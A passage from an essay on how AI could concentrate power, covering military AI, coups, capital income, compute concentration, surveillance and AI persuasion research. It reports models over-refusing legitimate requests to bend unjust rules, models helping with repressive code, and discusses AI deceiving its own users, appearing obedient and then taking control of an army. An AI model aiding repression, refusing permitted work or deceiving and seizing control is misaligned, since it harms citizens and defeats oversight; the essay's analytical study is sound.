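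This dispute is the closest thing so far to a refusal by an AI supplier. The government quickly found another company, so one supplier's refusal was a weak check. But the military could not stop using Claude immediately, which suggests that a supplier has some bargaining power once an army depends on its product. Hegseth's complaint also has some merit, because voters elect a president to direct the armed forces but have no say in who runs Anthropic.

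In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This second statement is narrower and might allow AI to act without human involvement in smaller operations.

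Chinese officials have made broader and vaguer statements. In its account of an earlier meeting in September, China said AI should stay "always under human control", which is also the title of Stan (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said much the same about AI development in general (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

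Even a detailed and binding agreement of this kind would do little to prevent a coup. If a president personally ordered an automated army to surround the legislature, a human would be in control of that decision. The agreement would protect people from machines that malfunction or act on their own, but protecting them from the president would require other people to have the power to refuse the order.

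### Would current AI refuse to help?

If AI systems reliably refused to take part in unlawful seizures of power, their refusals could replace some of the human refusals that automation removes. In March 2026, Hall ran an early test of whether they do, giving five leading models 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as building a mass surveillance system. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

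The models did much worse when the request looked like ordinary programming. Hall asked them to make small changes to software plainly meant for repression, such as fixing a bug in a database that scored citizens on their behaviour. All five complied almost every time. This is worrying because a large bureaucracy divides its work into small tasks, and few of the people or machines doing them would receive an order to overthrow the government.

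Those models are now several generations old, and newer results vary even more. *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post on a later round of Hall's test with 20 models, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. Only a small part of this research is specifically about coups. For instance, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 requests adapted from Hall's, twelve of them about military coups.

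*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on a wider range of requests. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take another party's power for oneself. In this last category, refusals rose from 13.8% when one individual would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would.

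The models thus gave at least partial help with most requests to take power from a society, but many of the requests in PowerBench were far milder than a coup. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that models often do before answering, and the models might have refused more often with it on. It is more troubling that, within each type of request, they found no clear sign that models treated users who were already dominant differently from newcomers. A human official might be much more alarmed if a president asked for help taking over a court than if a student did.

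Refusals by AI models can also hurt people resisting a coup. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help get around rules that were absurd, deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that deserved an exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In more than half of all cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they usually still refused. If coup leaders banned protests, models like these might refuse to help people organise one.

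All these tests used models much as ordinary customers get them. As Hall points out, they don't show what the head of an AI company could do by changing the model. Refusals are therefore most useful against officials who must use a model as its maker supplies it. They offer little protection against the maker, or against a president who can choose a more obedient model.

### Rivals, slow armies and fearful plotters

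Courts, legislatures, local governments and opposition parties will have their own AI, which they could use to notice a plot early and organise against it. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which plotters win by outsmarting their opponents, since the plotters would need a large lead in AI. Davidson also accepts that a company would find it much harder to stage a coup if another company's AI controlled half the army.

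The objection is weaker against a president with a loyal robot army. In the AXRP interview, Davidson notes that opponents can't install their own AI on robots that the government controls. A court could use excellent AI to write a ruling within minutes, but it would still need someone to enforce it. Rival institutions would do best to use their AI before the robots entered service, while those institutions could still refuse to fund them or change the rules. Legislators from the president's party might not do either, even with better advice.

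Armies also buy new equipment slowly. The American government chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. Military buyers worry about foreign spies and test for sabotage, so they would have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a machine. They would be much less likely to object to a machine that openly obeyed the president, because their inspections are designed to catch control by foreign governments such as China's.

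War can make militaries buy new weapons much faster. Ukraine bought more than a million drones in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. If American commanders believed China was about to field a superior automated army, they might accept machines they would otherwise test for a decade. Slow purchasing gives democracies time to write rules for automated forces, but a leader could use an emergency to eliminate that delay.

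Plotters might also fear that the AI would disobey them. Filan argues that a company leader with a comfortable life would hesitate to stage a coup if the AI had even a 1 in 20 chance of taking over for itself. He adds that an AI capable of deceiving the public on the leader's behalf might be deceiving the leader too. Davidson replies that a company could keep its best tests secret from the AI, and that companies may release powerful systems widely despite such risks, whether or not anyone is planning a coup. But he agrees that a plotter would have to put AI into the army faster than rivals did, and that real fear of disobedience would discourage this.

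That fear would probably deter some company leaders, who have a lot to lose, but it is less likely to deter the sort of person who already attempts coups. About half of coup attempts since 1950 have failed, and many of those who failed went to prison or died. In 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary company, sent his men towards Moscow and then called them back. He died in a plane crash two months later. A 5% risk from the AI would add little to the danger such people already accept.

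Alignment research would weaken this deterrent, since rulers would have less reason to fear AI they knew to be reliable. But unsolved alignment doesn't prevent a coup if the plotter wrongly believes the problem is solved. Davidson describes a president who overthrows the constitution using a robot army that appears to follow orders, then loses control to the machines. By then the citizens would have lost their democracy, and the president would be unable to restore it.

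## Could a lead in AI or great wealth concentrate power without a coup?

Power could become extremely concentrated without anyone overthrowing a government. People might lose their bargaining power as machines took over their work. Governments might come to depend on taxing AI companies rather than wages, or one company or country might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. All of this could happen legally, through ordinary decisions by people who only wanted to cut costs or balance a budget.

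### Wages when machines can do everything

National income goes mostly to workers, as wages, and to owners of capital, which is everything productive besides labour, from factories to a barber's scissors. In developed countries, the capital share has stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI could push it towards 100%.

Trammell and Patel argue that in the past, when rich people saved and bought more capital, wages rose. A worker has only two hands, so each extra hammer earns its owner less, while workers become scarcer relative to hammers and more valuable. A robot that needs no human operator changes this, because the thousandth robot can be almost as useful as the first. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless wars or other shocks interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think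 he was wrong about the past but will be right once machines can do all work.

The disagreement is largely about one number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when machines become relatively cheaper. In a standard model, the ratio of capital income to wages changes by the growth in machines per worker, raised to the power (e − 1) ÷ e, where e is the elasticity. Starting from a capital share of one third, this gives:

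| Elasticity | Capital share after 10 times more machines per worker | After 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 83% |
| Machines replace workers perfectly | 83% | 98% |

(With a low elasticity the capital share should have collapsed long ago. It hasn't, because inventors have kept finding ways to save labour.)

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, points out that most estimates of the elasticity are well below 1. Trammell and Patel agree, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. But all those estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people, so we can't infer from them what the elasticity would be if machines didn't.

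Wages depend heavily on whether AI can do everything or only nearly everything. If people remained essential for a few important services, spending would shift towards those services and wages could soar. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple model in which wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

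The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts the whole forecast, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He argues that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines took over farming, and he thinks it is contradictory to imagine that AI will do everything while property laws stay the same. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. But workers moved into factories and offices because machines couldn't yet do the work there. If AI could do everything, people could move only into jobs where customers want a human, such as the priesthood or professional football.

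Thompson's point about property is better, but if property law broke down, power would go to whoever controlled the AI systems, and they might be an even smaller group than the rich shareholders.

### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as wealth is now. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest figure on record for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

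They expect the American figure to rise above 0.75, because poorer people tend to own capital that should benefit less. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing, and a cheap house in Kansas City can't be used to build robots. Company shares should benefit much more, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022.

The gap could then keep growing. Rich people save more, and they can invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into. These companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% when Trammell and Patel wrote. If one family's fortune grows by 8% a year and another's by 6%, the ratio between them doubles in about 37 years.

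Even so, this alone would not be extreme concentration of power. Thousands of rich families would have competing interests, and a government could still tax them. But money would buy more power than it does now, because someone who wanted to run a large political campaign or a private security force could buy chips instead of hiring people.

### Jobs and wages so far

American figures from 2026 fit the early stages of such a change, but they also fit less dramatic explanations. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the labour market, reported in November that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and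 Brown, 2026). Most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

The researchers caution that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its recent average. That is a modest drop, though the share barely changed across the whole economy.

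Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes a group of white-collar industries that produce more than 40% of American output with 20% of the workers. Their output grew over three years while their employment fell 1.9% from its peak in November 2022. We would expect this if AI were replacing office workers, but any other improvement in productivity could have the same effect.

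Other evidence about jobs is more reassuring. In September, *The Economist* estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs since mid-2023, while people attributed 200,000 layoffs to it (SmarterArticles, *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived*, 2026). This doesn't contradict Burning Glass, because layoff counts don't include people who couldn't get hired.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations that use AI heavily, but found no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most, and top earners saw no significant change. If this is right, employers have so far gained more bargaining power than we would infer from the number of jobs alone. None of these studies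 measured capital's share of income, and none comes close to showing that human work is losing all its value.

### Governments that live on AI revenue

In 2025 the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine described an "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse of oil states, whose rulers can neglect their citizens because they don't need tax revenue from them. A government that earned most of its money from AI would likewise have less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, and less to lose by ignoring them.

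Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving their interests. One is explicit, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit and comes from governments' need for taxpayers, officials and police. Automation would weaken the implicit kind even if election laws stayed the same.

To see how large the change could be, suppose a country taxes all income at 30%, and wages start at 60% of income, about their share in the United States for over a century. Automation then makes the economy five times larger but cuts the wage share to 10%.

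| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 500 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 450 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 150 |
| Tax revenue from wages | 18 | 15 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |

Wages have fallen by only a sixth. But before automation, the government would have lost 60% of its revenue if every worker went on strike, and in practice more, because idle factories make no profit. After automation it would lose only 10%, leaving it 135 to spend, four and a half times its budget before automation.

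The comparison with oil is imperfect because an AI company can build its next data centre in another country, whereas an oilfield can't move. A government that lived on AI revenue might therefore have to please a few company owners, who would gain influence as citizens lost it. Another difference is that citizens of democracies would still have their votes, which Saudi citizens did not have when their government began to live on oil. The danger seems greatest for the three quarters of humanity who live in autocracies, because often their only influence comes from their rulers' need for them.

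Trammell and Patel dispute Garfinkel's 2021 claim that democracy would become unstable once most people's work had little value. They argue that power can come from the ability to cause serious damage as well as from being needed, and that a society could deliberately keep enough of that ability spread out for people to demand a say. They compare this to people going to the gym now that work no longer keeps most of them fit. But unlike going to the gym, keeping the means to do serious damage threatens others, so a ruler would have every reason to stop citizens from doing it, and so would many of their neighbours.

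### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and government may not keep each other in check, because influence works just as well in both directions. Voters could regulate companies that stopped serving people, but companies can also use their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades with smoking.

AI could concentrate power without anyone planning it. A company might replace its workers with AI and spend some of the extra profit on lobbying and advertising in favour of automation. Its competitors would automate too, partly in response and partly to stay in business. Workers would then have less income to give to campaigns, newspapers and unions, and the next law would favour the companies even more.

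Culture shapes what people want from politics. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, which limited how harmful they could become, because a movement that ruined its own members tended to die out. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could invent and spread ideas without depending on human followers. They also describe a milder outcome, which they compare to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these cultures have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their communities have little influence over the countries around them. Human culture could similarly flourish while people lost the ability to steer it.

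Some remedies might concentrate power further. If the state paid everyone an income from AI profits, people would depend on the state instead of employers, and the state could threaten to stop the payments. If the state protected people from manipulative AI, it would gain more control over what they read. This problem is real but easy to overstate. Pensioners in democracies already live on state payments, and politicians are usually afraid to anger them because they vote.

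Gradual disempowerment could end in two ways. A few owners and officials might keep control of the machines, which would be extreme concentration of power. Or they might hand one decision after another to AI, because those who checked everything fell behind, until no human was really in charge. Kulveit and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. Even then, a few people could hold most of the power for some years before that happened.

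*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while much of the economy still needed people, the process might stop too. Kulveit and colleagues also identify many pressures without measuring how strong they are. In the nineteenth century, British mill owners facing fierce competition warned that limits on child labour would ruin them, but Parliament passed the limits anyway. It could do so partly because the mills still needed adults and reformers had years to make their case.

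### How a few months could become a large lead

An intelligence explosion could quickly put one company far ahead. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that the leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She argues that during an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months would mean a far larger gap in ability.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and measure ability by how much research an AI system can do in a day. If that amount doubles every year, the leader's system can do 19% more research a day than its rivals' systems. If it doubles every month, the same three-month lead lets the leader's system do eight times as much.

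Cotra thinks the leader could then gain power without attacking anyone. Governments will increasingly need AI to protect them from other people's AI, for example by finding weaknesses in software before hackers do. If only one company's system were good enough, the police and the army would depend on that company, perhaps even for protection against its own products. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

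The argument depends heavily on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, as Cotra says herself. Better software may require experiments that take time and use scarce chips, which would give rivals a chance to catch up. Governments could also step in, and one commenter on her essay thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. That would stop a chief executive from outgrowing the government, but it might give a president the same power.

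### Turning a lead into dominance

A temporary lead in AI could have lasting effects. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that a company or country that was briefly ahead could sign exclusive deals for the best power plant sites, buy up rare minerals, file huge numbers of patents and influence regulations in its favour. It might also claim resources in space. Rivals that later developed equally good AI would then have fewer chips and less electricity to run it on.

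A leader could also simply outgrow everyone else. Take an actor that produces 2% of world output, roughly as much as Italy. Suppose its output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world's grows by 3%. After t years its share of world output is:

2 × 1.30ᵗ ÷ (2 × 1.30ᵗ + 98 × 1.03ᵗ)

The share reaches 6% after five years, 17% after ten, half after about 17 and 99% after about 36. If the advantage lasted only five years and everyone then grew at the same rate, the share would stay at 6%. That would be more than any country produces except the United States and China, but other people would still produce 94% of the total. Other assumptions give very different results:

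| Starting share | Growth per year | Share after 5 years | Years to reach half | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 3% | 59 | 129 |
| 2% | 30% | 6% | 17 | 36 |
| 2% | 100% | 36% | 6 | 13 |
| 25% | 30% | 52% | 5 | 24 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how automated factories might let an economy keep growing by 30% a year. No large economy has done this for long, and China grew by only about 10% a year over three decades. If each factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of them did so while the rest made goods to sell, their number would grow by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year. Robots might spread even faster. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked around the clock could replace labour worth $250,000 a year, so it would pay for itself within six months.

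A lead that takes 17 years to matter gives other people a long time to respond. An American company would have to keep its lead through at least four presidential elections, under governments that could tax the company or break it up. At 100% a year, it would need only six years, about as long as many laws take to pass and come into force. The danger therefore comes from a lead that takes only a few years to matter, or from a leader that already starts with a large share of the world economy.

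Growth might also speed up as an economy gets bigger, because a larger economy could build more AI and robots. In a toy model from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies follow the same accelerating path, one of them a year ahead. The leader is about 20 times larger at first and about 150 times larger a year later, though its lead is still one year.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, tests this idea against several objections. One is that if other countries traded freely with one another, the leader would have to outgrow their combined economy. A country with 25% of world output would then be outgrown by a bloc with 75%, so the leader would need more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

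No country makes everything it needs, and the United States would struggle to replace the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Davidson thinks a country might accept a temporary fall in output, or threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

Davidson is more impressed by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI would be most valuable if it could direct workers and factories around the world, so American companies would compete to sell it abroad. German factories might then produce new robots, and Germans would learn how to build them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. A group that had already seized the government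 might make that effort, or a bloc of allies that wanted to outgrow its rivals. He thinks it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible".

Even a bloc of allies might not stay together. If 51 people out of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of them could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson notes that this prospect might discourage people from starting. If it didn't, a large and fairly democratic alliance could shrink to a very small group.

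### How far ahead are the leaders now?

A few companies own most of the world's compute, but no single one comes close to owning all of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Stead and Hobbs's figure, more than two-thirds for just three companies, implies a higher concentration.)

The companies that build the most advanced models often rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them were using in December 2025, counted as the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

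| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

These developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and nobody can say with confidence whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the owners have some power over them because they can refuse to renew the leases.

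The leading AI companies' share of the world's compute could grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world makes chips, and spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The two companies would also still have to compete with each other.

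Rivals are not far behind in ability. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks, including programming, that made Anthropic's revenue soar.

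The gap isn't closing steadily, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. These comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. A four-month gap is reassuring only while progress continues at roughly its present speed. In the fast version of Cotra's scenario, the companies would look as close as they do now until shortly before one pulled away.

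### Competition, taxes and copying

Competition between AI companies limits each company's power and spreads the benefits of AI. If only one company sold advanced AI, it could charge a German factory almost everything the factory gained from using it, but with several sellers the factory would keep more of the gain. However, competition doesn't preserve the value of human work, and it would push companies to automate faster. It is therefore better at preventing one company from dominating than at protecting workers or voters.

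Taxes could slow a runaway leader considerably. If a tax cut the leader's growth from 30% a year to 15%, it would take about 35 years instead of 17 to go from 2% of world output to half. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in some ways, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and people tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than wages.

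Capital is hard to tax because it can leave. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries. When one country raises its taxes, the investor puts all new money into the other. If investments earn 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. If they earn 100%, this takes less than a year. Automated factories would also be easier to move, because they wouldn't need local workers.

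Countries could stop this by agreeing on a common tax, but such agreements are fragile. More than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15% on large companies in 2021, but in 2025 the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules. Even a successful tax would leave governments dependent on AI revenue, so it would limit the power of owners without restoring the influence citizens had as workers.

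Copying has the best record of the three, since no country has yet kept an important technology to itself for good. But copying might become harder. People spread ideas when they change jobs, publish papers or talk to friends, and if AI did a company's research, far fewer people would know its secrets.

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its technology by banning the export of textile machines and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America anyway and helped build spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. American output overtook Britain's within a century. By then Britain had used its lead to conquer much of its empire, which eventually covered about a quarter of the world's land. Many of its colonies did not become independent until the 1960s.

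## Could surveillance and persuasion stop people from resisting?

Britain lost its colonies partly because people in them organised parties, strikes and boycotts. Rulers can try to prevent such movements with surveillance, which helps them find the organisers and makes others afraid to join. Persuasion and control of information can work before people start to organise, by keeping them content with the government or unaware of how many others dislike it.

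Surveillance and persuasion have both needed a lot of staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that Chinese government employees posing as ordinary citizens wrote about 448 million social media comments a year.

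If AI did this work, rulers would depend on fewer people who might refuse orders or leak secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency, gave the agency's secrets to journalists, and two years later Congress restricted its collection of phone records. No government would knowingly buy an AI system that would leak its secrets to journalists.

### Finding and deterring opponents

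Dictators have trouble identifying their opponents because people hide their opinions from anyone who might arrest them. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that this ignorance benefits ordinary citizens. A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people who only grumble has to keep the grumblers happy with welfare and public services, so that the committed opponents find few followers. Once surveillance reveals who the committed opponents are, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. If Xu is right, surveillance also harms people who would never protest.

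Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese system of population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks. When someone on its blacklist books a train to Beijing to petition the central government, for instance, the system alerts the local police, who can stop the journey. About 40 of China's prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, ahead of about 280 others. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, using data on about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Counties with the finished system raised their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4% to 12% more than the rest, depending on the method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The shortfall in social spending was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so these counties weren't simply moving money to the police.

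The project's second phase added street cameras. Between 2006 and 2017, political arrests almost doubled in the 660 counties that piloted the cameras, relative to other counties. That is only about one extra arrest a year for every ten counties, though the lists behind this figure surely miss many cases. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. The data can't show whether surveillance had succeeded, as the first explanation implies, or was losing its effect, as the second implies.

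In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition reduces protest in China. Police there buy more of it after unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused the unrest. They therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside the police's control. They combined data on 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with data on nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

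Weather that favoured protest increased unrest less where the police had already bought more AI. An increase in police AI of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) weakened the weather's effect by a quarter. Where the police had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by half. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no detectable difference, which suggests that the reduction came from police use. Police forces with more AI also hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of their new recruits desk jobs.

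A quarter is a modest reduction, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is only borderline significant. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. But they did find that repression improves the technology. Within two years of winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, and they became three times as likely to start exporting.

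All these data predate the spread of capable language models, and newer figures are scarce. The researcher Daniela Stockmann says in Tech Policy Press' *New book challenges assumptions on digital governance in China* that collecting data on China has become very difficult. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely, because they watch themselves and one another. But the effect fades as people get used to the cameras and learn what they can get away with.

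Familiarity may also make people less likely to object. In a talk summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu argued that digital surveillance discourages political participation but can expand quickly without much resistance because it is so unintrusive. *Reassurance and pride* (2026) analyses 8,096 social media posts in which Chinese government and state-media accounts promote two camera networks, Skynet and Sharp Eyes. China's surveillance system still needs people, and in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how it merges digital technology with grassroots organisations.

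### What language models could add

Older systems could recognise a face or a keyword. Language models can also work out what people mean, including their jokes and code words. Suppose each of a country's 80 million people speaks or writes 16,000 words a day. A human would need about an hour to read one person's words for the day, so reading everyone's would take ten million people working eight-hour days. At ten cents per 750,000 words, roughly what the cheapest commercial models charge, AI could read it all for about $60 million a year. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost extra.

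False alarms would be a problem. Suppose 8,000 of the 80 million are organising against the government, and the AI judges 99% of people correctly. It would find 7,920 of the organisers but also flag about 800,000 innocent people, so 99 out of every 100 suspects would be innocent. Arresting them all would be indiscriminate repression, which Xu says stable dictatorships avoid because it turns the population against them. But AI could investigate every suspect further, which no human police force could do. A second check that was equally accurate, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would cut the number of innocent suspects to about 8,000.

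Even a ruler who knows every opponent needs someone to act against them. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew the march was coming, and thousands of police and soldiers were waiting, but the police and soldiers did not intervene. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Surveillance would be much more dangerous if machines could also make the arrests.

### How well AI persuades

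Unlike a political speech, a chatbot can answer each person's objections, and a single government or company could hold millions of such conversations at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in experiments in which 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

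Telling models to present facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than models told simply to persuade. Personal information about the listener added less than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to people. (They found no clear gain from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.) The files that governments and companies keep on people may therefore be more useful for finding opponents than for persuading them.

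Rulers would also struggle to keep persuasive AI to themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o, though it still relied on a powerful model to choose its replies.

Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to produce more errors. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors probably increased because a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of true ones.

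*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI that campaigned for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. The persuasive effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. They were smallest in the United States, perhaps because Americans had already heard so much about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Models that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary warning that AI can spread inaccuracies unevenly in this way even when told to be truthful.

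*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, with prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from how much it could write, since it produced 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

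The effects faded over time:

| Experiment | People | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, British political issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after one month (GPT-4o only) |
| Lin and colleagues, American election | About 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters, 1.5 towards Trump among likely Harris voters | About a third after more than a month |
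| Lin and colleagues, Canadian and Polish elections | About 3,600 | About 10 points among opposing voters | About a third after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, British political issues | 2,782 who answered again later | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

In the last of these experiments, the effect of the human persuaders had disappeared by the follow-up. One conversation with AI does have some lasting effect, but a government that relied on persuasion would probably have to keep persuading people.

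### Persuading people to act

Movements need people to act, and getting people to act is a different task from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

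That could help a government's opponents, who often have many sympathisers who stay at home, but it could equally help the government fill its own rallies. None of these experiments tested whether persuasion could stop sympathisers from acting, which is what a worried ruler would most want.

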